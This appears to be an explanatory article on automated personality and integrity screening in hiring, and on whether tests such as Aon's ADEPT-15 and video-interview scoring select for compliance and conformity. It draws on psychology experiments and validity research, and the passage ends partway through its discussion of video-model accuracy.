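# Automated screening for compliance and conformity in hiring, education and security vetting

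## What compliance and conformity are, and how a screening score works

Employers, schools and governments use software to score people on personality, fit or loyalty before admitting them. An applicant answers a questionnaire or records a video, a program turns the material into a number or a colour, and the institution uses that result to decide whom to consider further. Some of these scores favour people who go along with others and count against people who object. Few vendors sell a direct measure of obedience. Where screening does select for it, it tends to do so through traits with more appealing names, such as agreeableness, dependability or fit with a company's culture.

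In 2012 Kyle Behm, an engineering student in Georgia, applied online for an hourly job at Kroger, an American supermarket chain. The application had about 80 personality questions, where Behm marked how far he agreed with statements such as "You are always cheerful" and "You have no big worries". He had held similar jobs and knew someone at the local store. A Kroger employee told him that he had scored "red", a sign that he might ignore customers if he felt upset or angry. Kroger turned him down, and so did six other companies. Weber and Dwoskin reported the case in *Are workplace personality tests fair?* (The Wall Street Journal, 2014). They explain that scoring systems vary, but some sort applicants into red, yellow and green, and red applicants rarely get an interview. An executive at one testing company told them that the tests can remove the bottom 30% of applicants before an employer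 looks at a résumé.

Tests like this one are common. About 80% of the Fortune 500 use personality tests, and more than 80 million Americans a year complete an employment-related quiz, according to a 2023 Deloitte report cited by Fortune (2025). The format has changed since Behm applied. 404 Media, a technology news site, describes a Paradox.ai quiz in which applicants to FedEx, McDonald's and the owner of Olive Garden respond to slides of a blue cartoon alien. The employer sees how each applicant ranks on "agreeableness" and "emotional stability".

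### Conformity, compliance, obedience and agreeableness

Conformity means changing one's judgement or behaviour to match a group's. For example, a member of a hiring panel conforms if she thinks a candidate is weak but votes yes after hearing five colleagues praise him. She may have changed her opinion of him or only her vote. *Influencing and Conforming*, a BCcampus open textbook chapter, calls it private acceptance when a person's opinion changes and public compliance when only their outward behaviour does.

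For screening purposes, compliance means doing what a rule or a person in authority asks, whether or not one agrees. A cashier who applies a refund policy she thinks is unfair is complying. Social psychologists often use the word more broadly, for going along with any request, even a classmate's request to borrow lecture notes, an example from W. W. Norton's *What Is Social Influence?*. Obedience is narrower and means submitting to a demand from a more powerful authority figure. A warehouse worker obeys when he skips a safety check because his supervisor ordered him to. Dissent means openly disagreeing with a group or an authority, and it includes organising, refusing and reporting wrongdoing. The worker would be dissenting if he refused the order or reported it.

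Conformity, compliance and obedience are things people do in a situation, whereas agreeableness is a trait, a lasting tendency that covers trust, cooperation, politeness and avoidance of conflict. It is one of the Big Five traits in the standard model of personality. The others are openness (imagination and broad-mindedness), conscientiousness (self-discipline and a sense of duty), extraversion, and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood). Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues point out in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (2015) that one widely used version of the model includes "compliance" as a component of agreeableness, so the terms are easy to confuse.

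Agreeableness and compliance can still differ in a single person. An accountant may be patient, warm and popular, yet calmly refuse when her manager tells her to backdate an invoice. A tax inspector may quarrel with everyone in the office but always follow the manual. A score for agreeableness would rank the accountant above the inspector, so an employer who used it to measure compliance would rank them in the wrong order. How often this happens depends on how closely agreeableness correlates with compliance, which psychologists have tested in the laboratory.

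### What experiments show about the link

Solomon Asch ran the classic studies of conformity in the 1950s. He seated one real participant among six to eight confederates and had everyone say aloud which of three lines matched a reference line. On the critical trials, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer, and the participant answered second to last. The 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those trials.

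Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with five confederates per group and 202 usable participants. The error rate was 33% without payment and 25% among participants who earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. When the confederates answered correctly, almost nobody made a mistake. Franzen and Mader then had the groups answer yes-or-no political questions. 72% of participants agreed that trade unions should have more power when the confederates said yes, compared with 29% when the confederates said no. Across five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points.

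Franzen and Mader also measured the Big Five personality traits. Only openness made a detectable difference to how often people gave in to the group, with more open people conforming less. Agreeableness did not. They treat even the openness result as provisional because they measured each trait with just two questions. By contrast, in an earlier experiment they cite, in which 102 female students rated unfunny cartoons in public, the more agreeable and conscientious students conformed more, and openness was unrelated to conformity.

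The closest evidence on obedience comes from a television studio in Paris. Bègue and colleagues drew on a version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks. Participants in the French version believed they were taking part in a game show pilot. Each asked a hidden contestant, who was an actor, 27 questions and had to punish every wrong answer with a shock 20 volts stronger than the last, up to 460 volts. The shocks were fake, but from 80 volts the participant heard recorded grunts, then screams and pleas to stop, and finally silence near the end. If the participant hesitated, a host gave up to five prompts, such as "the rules say you must go on". In the standard version, 81% obeyed. When the host left the stage, 28% did, though only seven people took part in that condition.

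About eight months later, interviewers telephoned the participants who had faced a host throughout, said they were conducting an opinion poll, and asked them to describe themselves using a list of 40 adjectives. Sixty-six people took part. Bègue and colleagues then correlated each trait with the strongest shock the person had given. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.26 for agreeableness, 0.34 for conscientiousness, and close to zero for openness, extraversion and neuroticism. People who placed themselves further to the political left gave weaker shocks. So did women who reported that they had joined strikes, demonstrations or similar activism, or were ready to, but activism made no difference among men.

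A correlation of 0.26 means that agreeableness accounts for about 7% of the differences between people in how far they went. The sample was also small, and the 95% confidence interval for agreeableness runs from 0.03, which is almost no effect, to 0.47, which is a strong one. Participants answered the questionnaire after the game show, so the experience may have changed how they described themselves. Bègue and colleagues concede this possibility but think it unlikely. They also cite a 2012 experiment in which participants could refuse an unethical request and report it, and none of the standard personality measures distinguished the people who obeyed from those who did not. Agreeableness is probably modestly related to obedience to a person giving orders, but its relation to conformity with a group of equals is unsettled.

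### Reliability and validity

In a common scheme, each answer to a questionnaire has a value, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree". The program reverses the values for statements where agreement indicates less of a trait, adds up the values for all the statements about that trait, and compares the total with a cut-off. Vendors differ in the details, and employers can have the scoring adjusted to their demands. Weber and Dwoskin found that testing firms disclose little about their formulas, which they regard as proprietary.

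The total is meaningful only if it is reliable, which means that the same person gets a similar score when tested again. Researchers who can test people only once often report Cronbach's alpha instead, which measures how closely the answers to a scale's questions agree with each other. In the French study, alpha was 0.68 for agreeableness and 0.58 for extraversion, where 1 is perfect. Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker. If a trait truly correlates at 0.30 with some outcome, a scale with a reliability of 0.68 will show a correlation of only about 0.25 (0.30 multiplied by the square root of 0.68), even if the outcome is measured without error.

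Convergent validity is how far a new measure agrees with an established measure of the same trait. A company that claims to read agreeableness from a recorded interview can check this by giving the same people an established questionnaire and correlating the two sets of scores. Good agreement would show that the software measures what the questionnaire measures, but not that agreeable people do the job better.

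Predictive validity is the correlation between a score and a later outcome such as job performance. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, call it the most important property of a selection method. The direct way to measure it, as the test publisher SHL describes, is to score applicants, wait until those hired have been in the job for some time, and then compare their scores with their performance. A concurrent study is quicker because it tests current employees and collects their managers' ratings at about the same time. Roughly 80% of the studies behind the published averages are concurrent, according to Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Both designs normally leave out the people the employer turned away, such as Behm at Kroger, so nobody knows how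 they would have performed.

The choice of outcome matters a good deal when the trait being tested is agreeableness. Schmidt and Hunter note that most studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings. If a supervisor marks down employees who keep raising objections, a test that favours compliant people will predict the ratings, and part of its measured validity will reflect the supervisor's preference for compliance. The correlation alone cannot show how large that part is.

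### What a correlation is worth

An employer who knows the predictive validity of a score can work out what the score gains. Schmidt and Hunter give the rule as a product of three terms:

gain per hire = r × z × SD

Here r is the predictive validity, z is the average test score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant, and SD is the standard deviation of job performance, which measures how widely workers' performance varies. The gain is relative to choosing at random. Without SD, the formula gives the gain in standard deviations. Documentation on CRAN, the public library of software for the statistical language R, traces this version to a 1965 paper by Naylor and Shine.

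If scores follow a normal distribution and the employer hires the top half, z is about 0.798 (the square root of 2/π), or 0.80 when rounded. Average performance then rises by 0.08 standard deviations when r is 0.10, and by 0.24 when r is 0.30. The same test produces a larger gain if the employer hires a smaller share of applicants. Both values of r are realistic, since Sackett and colleagues estimate correlations of 0.10 for general measures of agreeableness and 0.31 for integrity tests, which are meant to gauge honesty.

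| Share of applicants hired | z | Gain at r = 0.10 | Gain at r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Schmidt and Hunter estimate that one standard deviation of performance is worth at least 40% of salary, or $16,000 a year in a $40,000 job. At $16,000, the top-half rule gains the employer about $1,300 per hire per year if r = 0.10 and about $3,800 if r = 0.30. Even the smaller gain is worthwhile for a company that hires thousands of people and pays little for each test.

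If a test's scores correlate with job performance at r = 0.10 and the lower-scoring half of applicants is rejected, about 47 of every 100 people rejected would have performed better than the average applicant. At r = 0.30, about 40 would have. A weak test can pay for itself across a large workforce even though it is wrong about individuals almost as often as a coin toss.

The rule also applies to anything else that correlates with the score, whether or not the employer cares about it. Suppose a company hires the top half of applicants on agreeableness, and the 0.26 correlation with obedience from the Paris studio holds in its offices. Its recruits would be about 0.21 standard deviations above the average applicant in obedience but only 0.08 in performance, the quality the company wanted. This is only an illustration, because the evidence is limited to 66 people on a fake game show. Within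 the study's confidence interval, the shift in obedience could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.4 standard deviations. If the Bern results are the better guide, there would be little or no shift in conformity to a group.

### Whyte's complaint, and three cases to keep apart

William H. Whyte accused personality tests of selecting for conformity before screening software existed, in *The Organization Man* (1956), a book about the employees of large American corporations. By Whyte's count, the share of corporations using such tests rose from a third to 60% between 1952 and 1954. Companies used them to decide on managers' promotions as well as on hiring. Beder, in *Organization Man*, quotes Whyte as calling the tests yardsticks that "reward the conformist, the pedestrian, the unimaginative". Whyte advised candidates to cheat by choosing the most conventional answer and, when in doubt,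 posing as someone who believed "I like things pretty much the way they are". A 1957 notice in Partisan Review called the advice "genuinely subversive" because a reader could act on it. Behm knew he could have given more agreeable answers, but told Weber and Dwoskin he had not thought it ethical.

Whyte's complaint combines charges that need different evidence. According to Beder's account, the tests purported to assess a manager's "potential loyalty" to the organisation. When an institution openly says it wants to keep out people who may prove disloyal, its own words establish its aim, but whether the score can identify those people remains an open question. "Dissent risk" here means any score or flag that estimates how likely a person is to object, organise, leak or be disloyal.

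More often an employer wants something else and may get conformity as a by-product. Ellin (2012), in *Woman Sues Over Personality Test Job Rejection*, describes an earlier version of Kroger's test, which was meant to predict whether a cashier would be friendly and communicate well with customers. If cheerful, untroubled people are also less likely to object to things, such a test reduces the number of objectors hired, even if nobody intended that. To show this, a researcher has to find a correlation between the score and later dissent, whatever the employer's motives.

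In cases of alleged intent, a critic or a rejected applicant accuses an employer of using an ordinary-looking test to weed out troublemakers. A workforce with few dissenters does not prove the accusation, because a test that screened them out only as a by-product would produce the same pattern. Proof would have to come from internal instructions, a vendor's sales material or the testimony of the people who chose the questions and set the cut-offs.

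## Personality questionnaires that score agreeableness and rule-following

In February 2020 the online application for an entry-level job at CVS, an American pharmacy chain, included a choice between two statements: "It is important to question authority" and "If my manager tells me to do something, I always do it". Rieke, Janardan and colleagues found the question while applying to 15 large employers of hourly workers for *Essential Work*. Five of the employers gave them a personality test. The question tests compliance almost directly, but they could see only what an applicant sees, so they do not know which answer CVS preferred or whether the answer counted. They suspect that such questions may help employers avoid hiring union supporters, but without the scoring key, nobody has shown that this is the intent.

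### From a pair of statements to a rejection

More is public about ADEPT-15, the Adaptive Employee Personality Test, which the consulting firm Aon sells to employers in many industries. People have taken it more than 8 million times, according to Aon's fact sheet *ADEPT-15 Adaptive Employee Personality Test* (2022). Much of the detail comes from a technical manual that Aon has since taken offline. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, quotes the manual at length in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*, where it accuses Aon of misleading marketing. Although the ACLU is Aon's opponent, its account of how the test works relies mainly on Aon's own documents.

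In Aon's ADEPT-15, the applicant sees two statements at a time, picks the one she agrees with more and marks how strongly she agrees. She cannot skip a question, accept both statements or reject both. Aon pairs statements that sound about equally flattering, so that she cannot just choose the nicer one. The ACLU's *Model Card for gridChallenge Cognitive Assessment* (2024), which also summarises ADEPT-15, gives "I work well with other people" and "People who know me best say I am level-headed" as sample statements. If these came up together, choosing the first would raise her estimated cooperativeness relative to her composure, even if both statements were true of her.

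After each answer, the ADEPT-15 program re-estimates the applicant's traits and selects the next pair of statements from several hundred thousand possible combinations. Tevera (2024), in *Construct Validation of the ADEPT-15 Questionnaire in South Africa*, explains the method, item response theory, which estimates the same trait using a different set of questions for each person. The program looks for the question that adds the most information at that point. For example, two very accommodating people would both agree with a mild statement about helping colleagues, so a more demanding statement is better for distinguishing them. An adaptive test therefore needs fewer questions than a fixed one. ADEPT-15 takes about 25 to 30 minutes.

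The program then compares her results with those of a reference group, usually the general adult population, and gives her a score from 1 to 9 on each trait. Employers can buy several kinds of report. Aon's *Reports for ADEPT-15* describes the recruitment version, which ties the results to a job description and shows the employer her scores on the competencies considered essential for the job, along with an overall match score. According to Aon's manual, employers can also set up the test to assess fit with their culture or values, though the ACLU could not establish from public material how this works in practice.

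Finally, the employer decides whom to drop. It can combine scores from several tests and use the total to rank or sort applicants. In its marketing, Aon mentions one company that screened out 62% of applicants with its assessment. Even mild cut-offs on several traits can together reject a similar share. On a conventional nine-point scale, about 23% of the reference group score 3 or lower, so an employer that requires at least a 4 on one trait rejects roughly that share. Requiring the same score on each of three unrelated traits rejects about 54% (1 − 0.77³).

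### Which traits reward going along

Ten of Aon's 15 traits come from splitting each of the Big Five in two. Agreeableness becomes Cooperativeness and Sensitivity, and conscientiousness becomes Drive and Structure. Extraversion becomes Assertiveness and Liveliness, openness becomes Conceptual and Flexibility, and emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, becomes Composure and Positivity. Aon added Humility, Awareness, Mastery, Ambition and Power, which it traces to research on leadership and learning. Its video interview tool scores applicants' spoken answers using the same model.

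Six of the traits clearly bear on whether someone goes along with others. The descriptions below condense those Tevera reproduces from Aon's manual. The last column is an inference from those descriptions, which do not show how high and low scorers behave when they disagree with a manager.

| Trait | Low scorers | High scorers | End closer to going along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperativeness | Independent, often prefer to work alone | Team-oriented, accommodating, easily exploited | High |
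| Sensitivity | Tough-minded, candid | Kind, but reluctant to criticise | High |
| Humility | Proud, tactically skilled, sometimes manipulative | Modest and honest, weaker at defending their own interests | High |
| Structure | Comfortable with ambiguity, less organised | Careful, orderly, conscious of rules | High |
| Assertiveness | Cautious about sharing opinions, may give in too easily | Outspoken, sometimes confrontational | Low |
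| Power | Willing to let others take control | Want to lead and direct | Low |

Aon's interpretation guide, which the ACLU quotes, advises employers to consider scores at both extremes carefully, so an extremely accommodating applicant could raise a concern, as could an extremely independent one. Whether a high or low score helps an applicant depends on the job profile. A company hiring a sales director might look for high Assertiveness and Power, while one hiring payroll clerks might look for high Structure and treat Assertiveness as irrelevant or even unwelcome.

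An older Aon test for managers, called shapes, can count independence against a candidate. It measures 18 traits and combines them into competencies. One trait, "autonomous", covers acting on one's own initiative and expressing one's views freely. In the chart linking traits to competencies, which Tevera reproduces, autonomy strongly raises a candidate's score for "Initiative and Responsibility" and strongly lowers it for "Execution". The Execution score also rises with a focus on results and with conscientiousness, which in this test includes respect for rules and procedures.

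Suppose two candidates each score 6 out of 10 on every trait except autonomy, where one scores 8 and the other 4. The chart shows only plus and minus signs, so this example counts each sign as one unit of weight. For Execution, the more independent candidate gets 6 + 6 − (2 × 8) = −4, and the other gets 6 + 6 − (2 × 4) = 4. Initiative and Responsibility adds results focus, twice autonomy and twice achievement, so the independent candidate gets 34 and the other gets 26. An employer that selects on Execution alone would favour the manager who is less inclined to speak freely. Aon's stated aim is to predict how well managers carry out their work, so the preference for conformity is a by-product, but this is still a documented case of a commercial score that counts openly expressing one's views against a candidate.

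### Whether the scores are stable

Aon gave ADEPT-15 to the same people twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of scores was below 0.7 for 10 of the 15 traits and only 0.44 for Awareness, which covers self-reflection and openness to feedback. The ACLU found these figures in the manual and compared them with a blog post in which Aon tells employers not to invest in tests with a reliability below 0.7.

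Suppose an employer rejects the lower-scoring half of applicants on one trait, and scores follow a normal distribution. With a retest correlation of 0.7, about 25 of every 100 applicants would land on the other side of the cut-off if they took the test again two weeks later. With a correlation of 0.44, about 35 would, and if the scores were pure chance, 50 would. A match score that combines several traits should be steadier, because some of the random errors cancel out.

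Little independent evidence also shows that ADEPT-15 measures the traits its scales are named after. Tevera found few published validation studies, then compared the test with shapes, a questionnaire from the same company, using the results of 545 people who had taken both during a training course in South Africa. Together, the shapes traits accounted for an average of 17% of the variation in each ADEPT-15 trait, ranging from 4% for Awareness to 32% for Conceptual and Power. That average corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41, which is modest for two tests based on the same model of personality, although they divide personality differently and so wouldn't agree perfectly. The modest result is more credible because Tevera worked for the firm that distributes Aon's tests in Africa.

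### How well agreeableness and conscientiousness predict performance

Aon says in its fact sheet that top-scoring people are three times as likely to be top performers and twice as likely to be "a cultural fit". It does not define "top-scoring" or identify the comparison group, so these ratios cannot be converted into a predictive validity. The best general guide to predictive validity is the research on Big Five questionnaires as a group.

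Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review put the predictive validity of conscientiousness at 0.31. Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.21 in estimates first published in 2022. They also reported how much validity varies between settings, which the earlier review omitted. The range in the table covers the middle 80% of settings, calculated from the means and standard deviations they reported.

| Measure | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Middle 80% of settings |
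|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness, general questions | – | 0.10 | −0.08 to 0.28 |
| Agreeableness, questions about work | – | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness, general questions | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.40 |
| Conscientiousness, questions about work | – | 0.25 | about 0.25 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |

The older figures were too high mainly because of a statistical correction. Employees vary less than applicants on whatever trait the employer used to select them, and this narrower range makes correlations look weaker. Researchers correct for it with a formula that uses U, the standard deviation among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees:

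corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

The range of test scores is often narrower among people hired than among applicants, which lowers the observed correlation (r) between scores and job performance. Reviewers correct for this using U, the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. If r is 0.20 and U is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.29. The formula is sound, but reviewers took values of U from studies that followed applicants and applied them to studies of current employees, who had rarely been hired using the test. For those employees U is usually close to 1, so the corrected correlation should stay near 0.20.

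Oh, Le and Roth, who criticized the revision, identified conditions in which the range of scores can narrow substantially among current employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, but only when the new test correlates above about 0.70 with the original hiring method and the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer. They consider it implausible that the typical study meets both conditions.

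The link between agreeableness and job performance varies across workplaces, and that variation matters more than the average. In some workplaces, more agreeable employees perform slightly worse. Questions about behaviour at work predict performance nearly twice as well as general questions. The ACLU notes that many ADEPT-15 statements are general. Its client remembered one as "I tend to avoid large groups of people".

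Conscientiousness predicts job performance better than agreeableness does, but selecting for it may also select more strongly for obedience, since it had the stronger link with obedience in the Paris game show study. If that result carried over to the workplace, an employer that hired the top half of applicants on conscientiousness would raise average performance by 0.17 standard deviations and average obedience by 0.27. Testing for conscientiousness may also add little to the employer's ability to predict performance if it already uses other methods. When Sackett and colleagues combined six common selection methods to predict performance as accurately as possible, conscientiousness received a weight of −0.04, compared with 0.39 for structured interviews and 0.28 for integrity tests.

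### Where agreeableness helps and where it does not

Agreeableness is most useful in jobs that depend on cooperation. Tevera cites studies in which agreeable team members communicated better and formed more cohesive teams, which often improved their work on shared tasks. *Five-Factor Model of Personality and Performance in Jobs Involving Interpersonal Interactions* (Mount, Barrick and Stewart, 1998) found that agreeableness also predicted performance in service jobs where employees deal with customers one at a time, though less strongly than in teamwork.

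Agreeableness is only weakly related to leadership. *Personality and Leadership* (Judge, Bono and colleagues, 2002) put the correlation at 0.08, the weakest of the Big Five, against 0.31 for extraversion. The test publisher Assessio warns customers that very agreeable people may enter "overly obedient relationships" and that middling scores may suit leaders best. Similarly, research that Tevera cites found that people regarded leaders with too much or too little assertiveness as ineffective. If performance peaks at middling scores, an employer that prefers higher ones will pick some of the wrong people.

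A screen for agreeableness would often mark down qualities that help in creative work. *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity* (Feist, 1998) found that creative people tended to be less conventional, more dominant and more hostile than others. Agreeable people also tend to earn less, and *Do Nice Guys—and Gals—Really Finish Last?* (Judge, Livingston and Hurst, 2012) found a much larger gap among men than among women. Lower pay does not show that agreeable people do worse work, because they may ask for less. Some employers could count that as an advantage.

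### Integrity tests

Integrity tests are designed to identify applicants who will steal, break rules or otherwise harm their employer. Some contain direct questions about honesty, such as whether the applicant has ever taken goods from work or how severely a company should punish theft. Others resemble ordinary personality questionnaires, with questions about impulsiveness, rule-following and attitudes to authority. Integrity tests spread after 1988, when Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which barred most private employers from giving lie detector tests to job applicants. Written tests were a legal substitute.

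Vendors describe these products in terms close to loyalty screening. Aon's *Control People Risk With Behavioral Assessments* calls employees an organisation's "greatest asset and its most volatile". It offers questionnaires that can "sift out unsuitable applicants" early, and assessments of "loyalty, honesty, integrity and commitment" to help prevent financial loss, sabotage and damage to the employer's brand. Aon does not say that it counts disagreement as disloyalty. An employer worried about its brand might see a thief and a whistleblower as similar risks, but the sales material does not show whether the assessments would score them alike.

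Researchers disagree about how well integrity tests predict job performance. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993), in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, pooled 665 correlations covering 576,460 data points and estimated a validity of 0.41 for supervisors' ratings of job performance. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, estimated 0.15. Using Schmidt and Hunter's estimate of what good performance is worth, an employer that hires the top half of applicants for a $40,000 job would gain about $5,200 per hire per year if the first figure is right, and about $1,900 if the second is.

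The two reviews drew on different evidence. Van Iddekinge and colleagues were responding to concerns about weak methods and heavy reliance on test publishers' unpublished data, so they included only studies that met professional standards, which left 104. Their reply to critics, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), reports that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the 1993 review qualified. The average validity for job performance was also higher in studies by test publishers, at 0.27, than in studies by others, at 0.12. Publishers have a financial interest in high figures and can choose which results to release, although they may also run larger or better-designed studies. A smaller part of the gap between the two reviews comes from the correction for narrowed range, which the 1993 review applied throughout. When Van Iddekinge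 and colleagues tried it, their estimate rose only to 0.18.

Defenders of the tests objected at once. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, replied that the new review used only part of the available data and counted some scales that were not integrity tests. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, argued that the review's results confirmed a meaningful link between the tests and misconduct, and that its cautious conclusions came from its limited scope. Sackett and colleagues' later figure of 0.31 lies between the two estimates. Their range of 0.05 to 0.57 suggests that an employer should not assume its own test performs near the average.

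The correlation between test scores and misconduct depends heavily on how researchers measure misconduct. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.11 when other people reported it, and 0.15 when researchers used company records. Part of the difference may be real, since employees know about their own thefts that nobody else noticed. But someone who admits to bad behaviour on a hiring test will probably also admit to it in a later survey, which would raise the self-report correlation even if the test could not identify the worst offenders.

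The definition of misconduct is also broad. An earlier version of the 1993 review, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, found that the tests predicted "organizationally disruptive behaviors" in general better than they predicted theft alone. The published version lists disciplinary problems and absenteeism alongside theft. A warehouse worker whose manager disciplines him for refusing an unsafe order could appear in such data as a disciplinary problem. If cases like his are common, a test that predicts misconduct is partly predicting dissent. The pooled figures cannot show whether this is so, because they do not separate such refusals from theft.

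### Faking and the dispute over low validity

Applicants can often guess which answers an employer wants. Exaggeration changes the ranking only if some applicants exaggerate more than others. Those who do are then overrepresented among the top scorers, especially when the employer is very selective. Suppose that a fifth of applicants raise their scores by one standard deviation and are otherwise no different from the rest. They would make up about 40% of the top-scoring 30% and about 55% of the top-scoring 10%.

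Forced choices such as those in ADEPT-15 are meant to prevent faking, because neither statement in a pair sounds much better than the other. They work less well when the job makes the safer answer obvious. Someone applying to work on the tills at CVS can easily see that doing what the manager says is a safer answer than questioning authority. An applicant who believes in questioning authority but chooses the other statement is showing the outward compliance that the question asks about, so even a faked answer could carry some information. It would take a study of later behaviour to find out whether people who fake such answers also keep quiet once they are in the job.

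*Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007) brought together five former editors of leading journals in the field. They concluded that faking is unavoidable but perhaps not the main problem. In their view, the main problem is that personality tests predict job performance very poorly, even before anyone corrects for faking. They urged employers to reconsider using published self-report tests for hiring and called for research into alternatives.

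Ones, Dilchert and colleagues (2007), in *In Support of Personality Assessment in Organizational Settings*, answered that judging the tests one trait at a time is misleading. Several traits together predict more than any single one, and measures that combine them, such as integrity tests, do better still. This argument relied on the 1993 estimate for integrity tests, which Van Iddekinge and colleagues challenged in 2012. Tett and Christiansen (2007), in *Personality Tests at the Crossroads*, argued that a trait can help in one job and hurt in another, so an average across all jobs hides useful predictions in both directions. The spread that Sackett and colleagues found for agreeableness is consistent with this.

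Under Tett and Christiansen's defence, employers need evidence that the trait matters in the particular job they are filling. Aon markets ADEPT-15 for all roles and levels. According to the ACLU's model card, it is unknown whether employers that use the test have done their own validation studies.

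## Inferring personality from interviews, résumés and photographs

Some software scores applicants' personality from material they provide for another purpose, such as interview answers, a résumé or a profile photograph, without asking them to describe it. In an automated video interview, an applicant records answers to set questions with no interviewer present, and a program scores the recording. *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021) reports that one vendor had conducted more than a million of these interviews by mid-2019.

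Aon sells a tool of this kind, vidAssess-AI, which uses the same traits as the company's ADEPT-15 questionnaire. Aon links interview questions to particular traits, and the program transcribes the applicant's answers and looks for words and phrases associated with those traits. An applicant who describes an argument with a colleague might therefore get a score for Cooperativeness or Assertiveness without being asked about either trait. The ACLU, which compiled this account from public information, knew of no public validation study of the tool as of October 2024. The best evidence comes from academic researchers who built similar systems and published their results.

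### From a recording to a score

Hickman and colleagues first turned each recording into a long list of numbers. Software transcribed the speech and counted words, two-word phrases and categories of words, such as those expressing anxiety. It also measured the pitch, loudness and speed of the voice, and tracked head position and 19 facial muscle movements. People then scored each interviewee's personality, so that the program had something to learn from. Finally, a statistical method called elastic net regression gave each feature a weight, chosen to bring the weighted total close to the human scores. For a new applicant, the program needs only the recording:

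score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here b is a starting value, each x is a feature, such as how often the applicant says "help", and each w is the weight of that feature.

Words accounted for about 87% of the weight in the models for agreeableness. Hickman and colleagues trained three of these models on different sets of interviews, and in all three, the word "love", phrases containing "help" and a voice free of hoarseness raised the score. If each "help" added 0.05 points, a man who used the word six times in a story about a colleague would score 0.25 points higher than a man who used it once in the same story. The program counted "didn't help" separately from "help" but had no such rule for "refused to help", so under two of the three models, an applicant who said she refused to help her manager hide an accident could gain points for agreeableness.

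With a large language model, the developer doesn't need to count words and can instead give the model the transcript and ask for a score from 1 to 5 on each trait. The model uses context, so it can distinguish helping from refusing to help, but an employer can no longer inspect a list of words and weights to see what raised the score.

### Self-reports and observers' ratings

A program can learn from scores based on questionnaires the interviewees fill in or from ratings by observers who watch the recordings. Hickman and colleagues tried both, treating self-reports as a measure of identity (how people see themselves) and observers' ratings as a measure of reputation (how they come across to others). An engineer who thinks of himself as warm and forgiving may strike a stranger as cold in a five-minute video. A program that reproduced his self-report would then score him high on agreeableness,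 while one that reproduced the stranger's rating would score him low.

Self-reports and observers' ratings of personality often differ. In Hickman and colleagues' interviews, the two measures of agreeableness correlated at 0.30 on average. In *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.25 among 646 American adults who completed a mock application for a management traineeship. They used the six-trait HEXACO model, in which agreeableness mostly concerns patience and forgiveness. Participants were asked how they usually react when someone annoys them, and at least three raters, each with nine hours of training, scored every answer. Even if a program reproduced those ratings perfectly, its scores would correlate at only 0.25 with the participants' own questionnaires.

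Zhang and colleagues also had professional recruiters rate the same people on four competencies and on their overall suitability for the traineeship. The observers' personality ratings explained roughly 18% to 27% of the variation in the recruiters' scores, compared with 3% to 11% for self-reports. The recruiters had watched the same recordings as the observers, so a participant who made a good impression could do well with both groups whether or not she would be good at the job. This limits how strongly the result supports training software on observers' ratings.

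The recruiters' overall rating was most closely tied to "social versatility", the ability to adapt one's behaviour to many social situations. Social versatility had a weight of 0.41 in the statistical model, while integrity had the lowest weight, at 0.14. These weights are only a rough guide because the competency ratings overlapped so much. Still, a program trained on such scores could reward adaptability more than integrity, which would favour conformity as a by-product.

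### How well the video models worked

Hickman and colleagues used 1,073 mock interviews with online workers and students, in three sets with different questions. They tested each model on people from its own set who were not in its training data, and then on people from the other sets. The second test is closer to commercial practice, because some vendors let employers write their own questions. They also interviewed 99 students twice, about 16 days apart on average, to see whether the scores were stable.

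| Trait | Trained on observers, same questions | Trained on observers, new questions | Trained on self-reports, new questions | Repeat interview, trained on observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Extraversion | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Emotional stability | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Openness | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

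The first three columns of figures show how closely the software's scores correlated with the kind of human score it was trained on. Models trained on self-reports barely worked on new questions. Those trained on observers' ratings did best on extraversion, which is easy to hear in how loudly and quickly someone talks, and much worse on agreeableness.

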